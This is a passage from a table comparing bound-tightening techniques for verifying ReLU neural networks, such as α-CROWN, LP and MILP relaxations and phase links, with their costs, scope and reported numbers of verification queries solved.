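| α-CROWN, 20 iterations | About 410,000 multiplications, plus gradients | The same, with optimized slopes | Before the search in this test | Zhao and colleagues: 61 of 85 queries solved |
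| LPs | Two LPs | All earlier layers, with triangle relaxations | Usually before the search | *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*: final MILP time 43% lower than with interval bounds |
| MILPs | Two MILPs | All earlier layers, with exact ReLUs | Before the search | Zhao and colleagues: 79 of 85 queries solved |
| Forward-backward analysis | Up to four LPs per backward pass | Later layers and the output constraint | Before the search | Wu, Barrett and colleagues: one backward pass raised the number solved from 233 to 270 of 298 |
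| Iterative propagation | One solver call per pass | The whole query | Before the search | Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues: number solved rose from 566 to 574 of 680 |
| Partial multi-neuron relaxation | Many bound calculations for two or three neurons, then LPs for the others | Joint constraints and the output constraint | Before the search | Shmuel and Katz: number solved rose from 202 to 301 of 344 |
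| Phase links | Tests on pairs of neurons | Two neurons in the same or consecutive layers | During the search | Botoeva and colleagues: time about a third lower, no additional queries solved |
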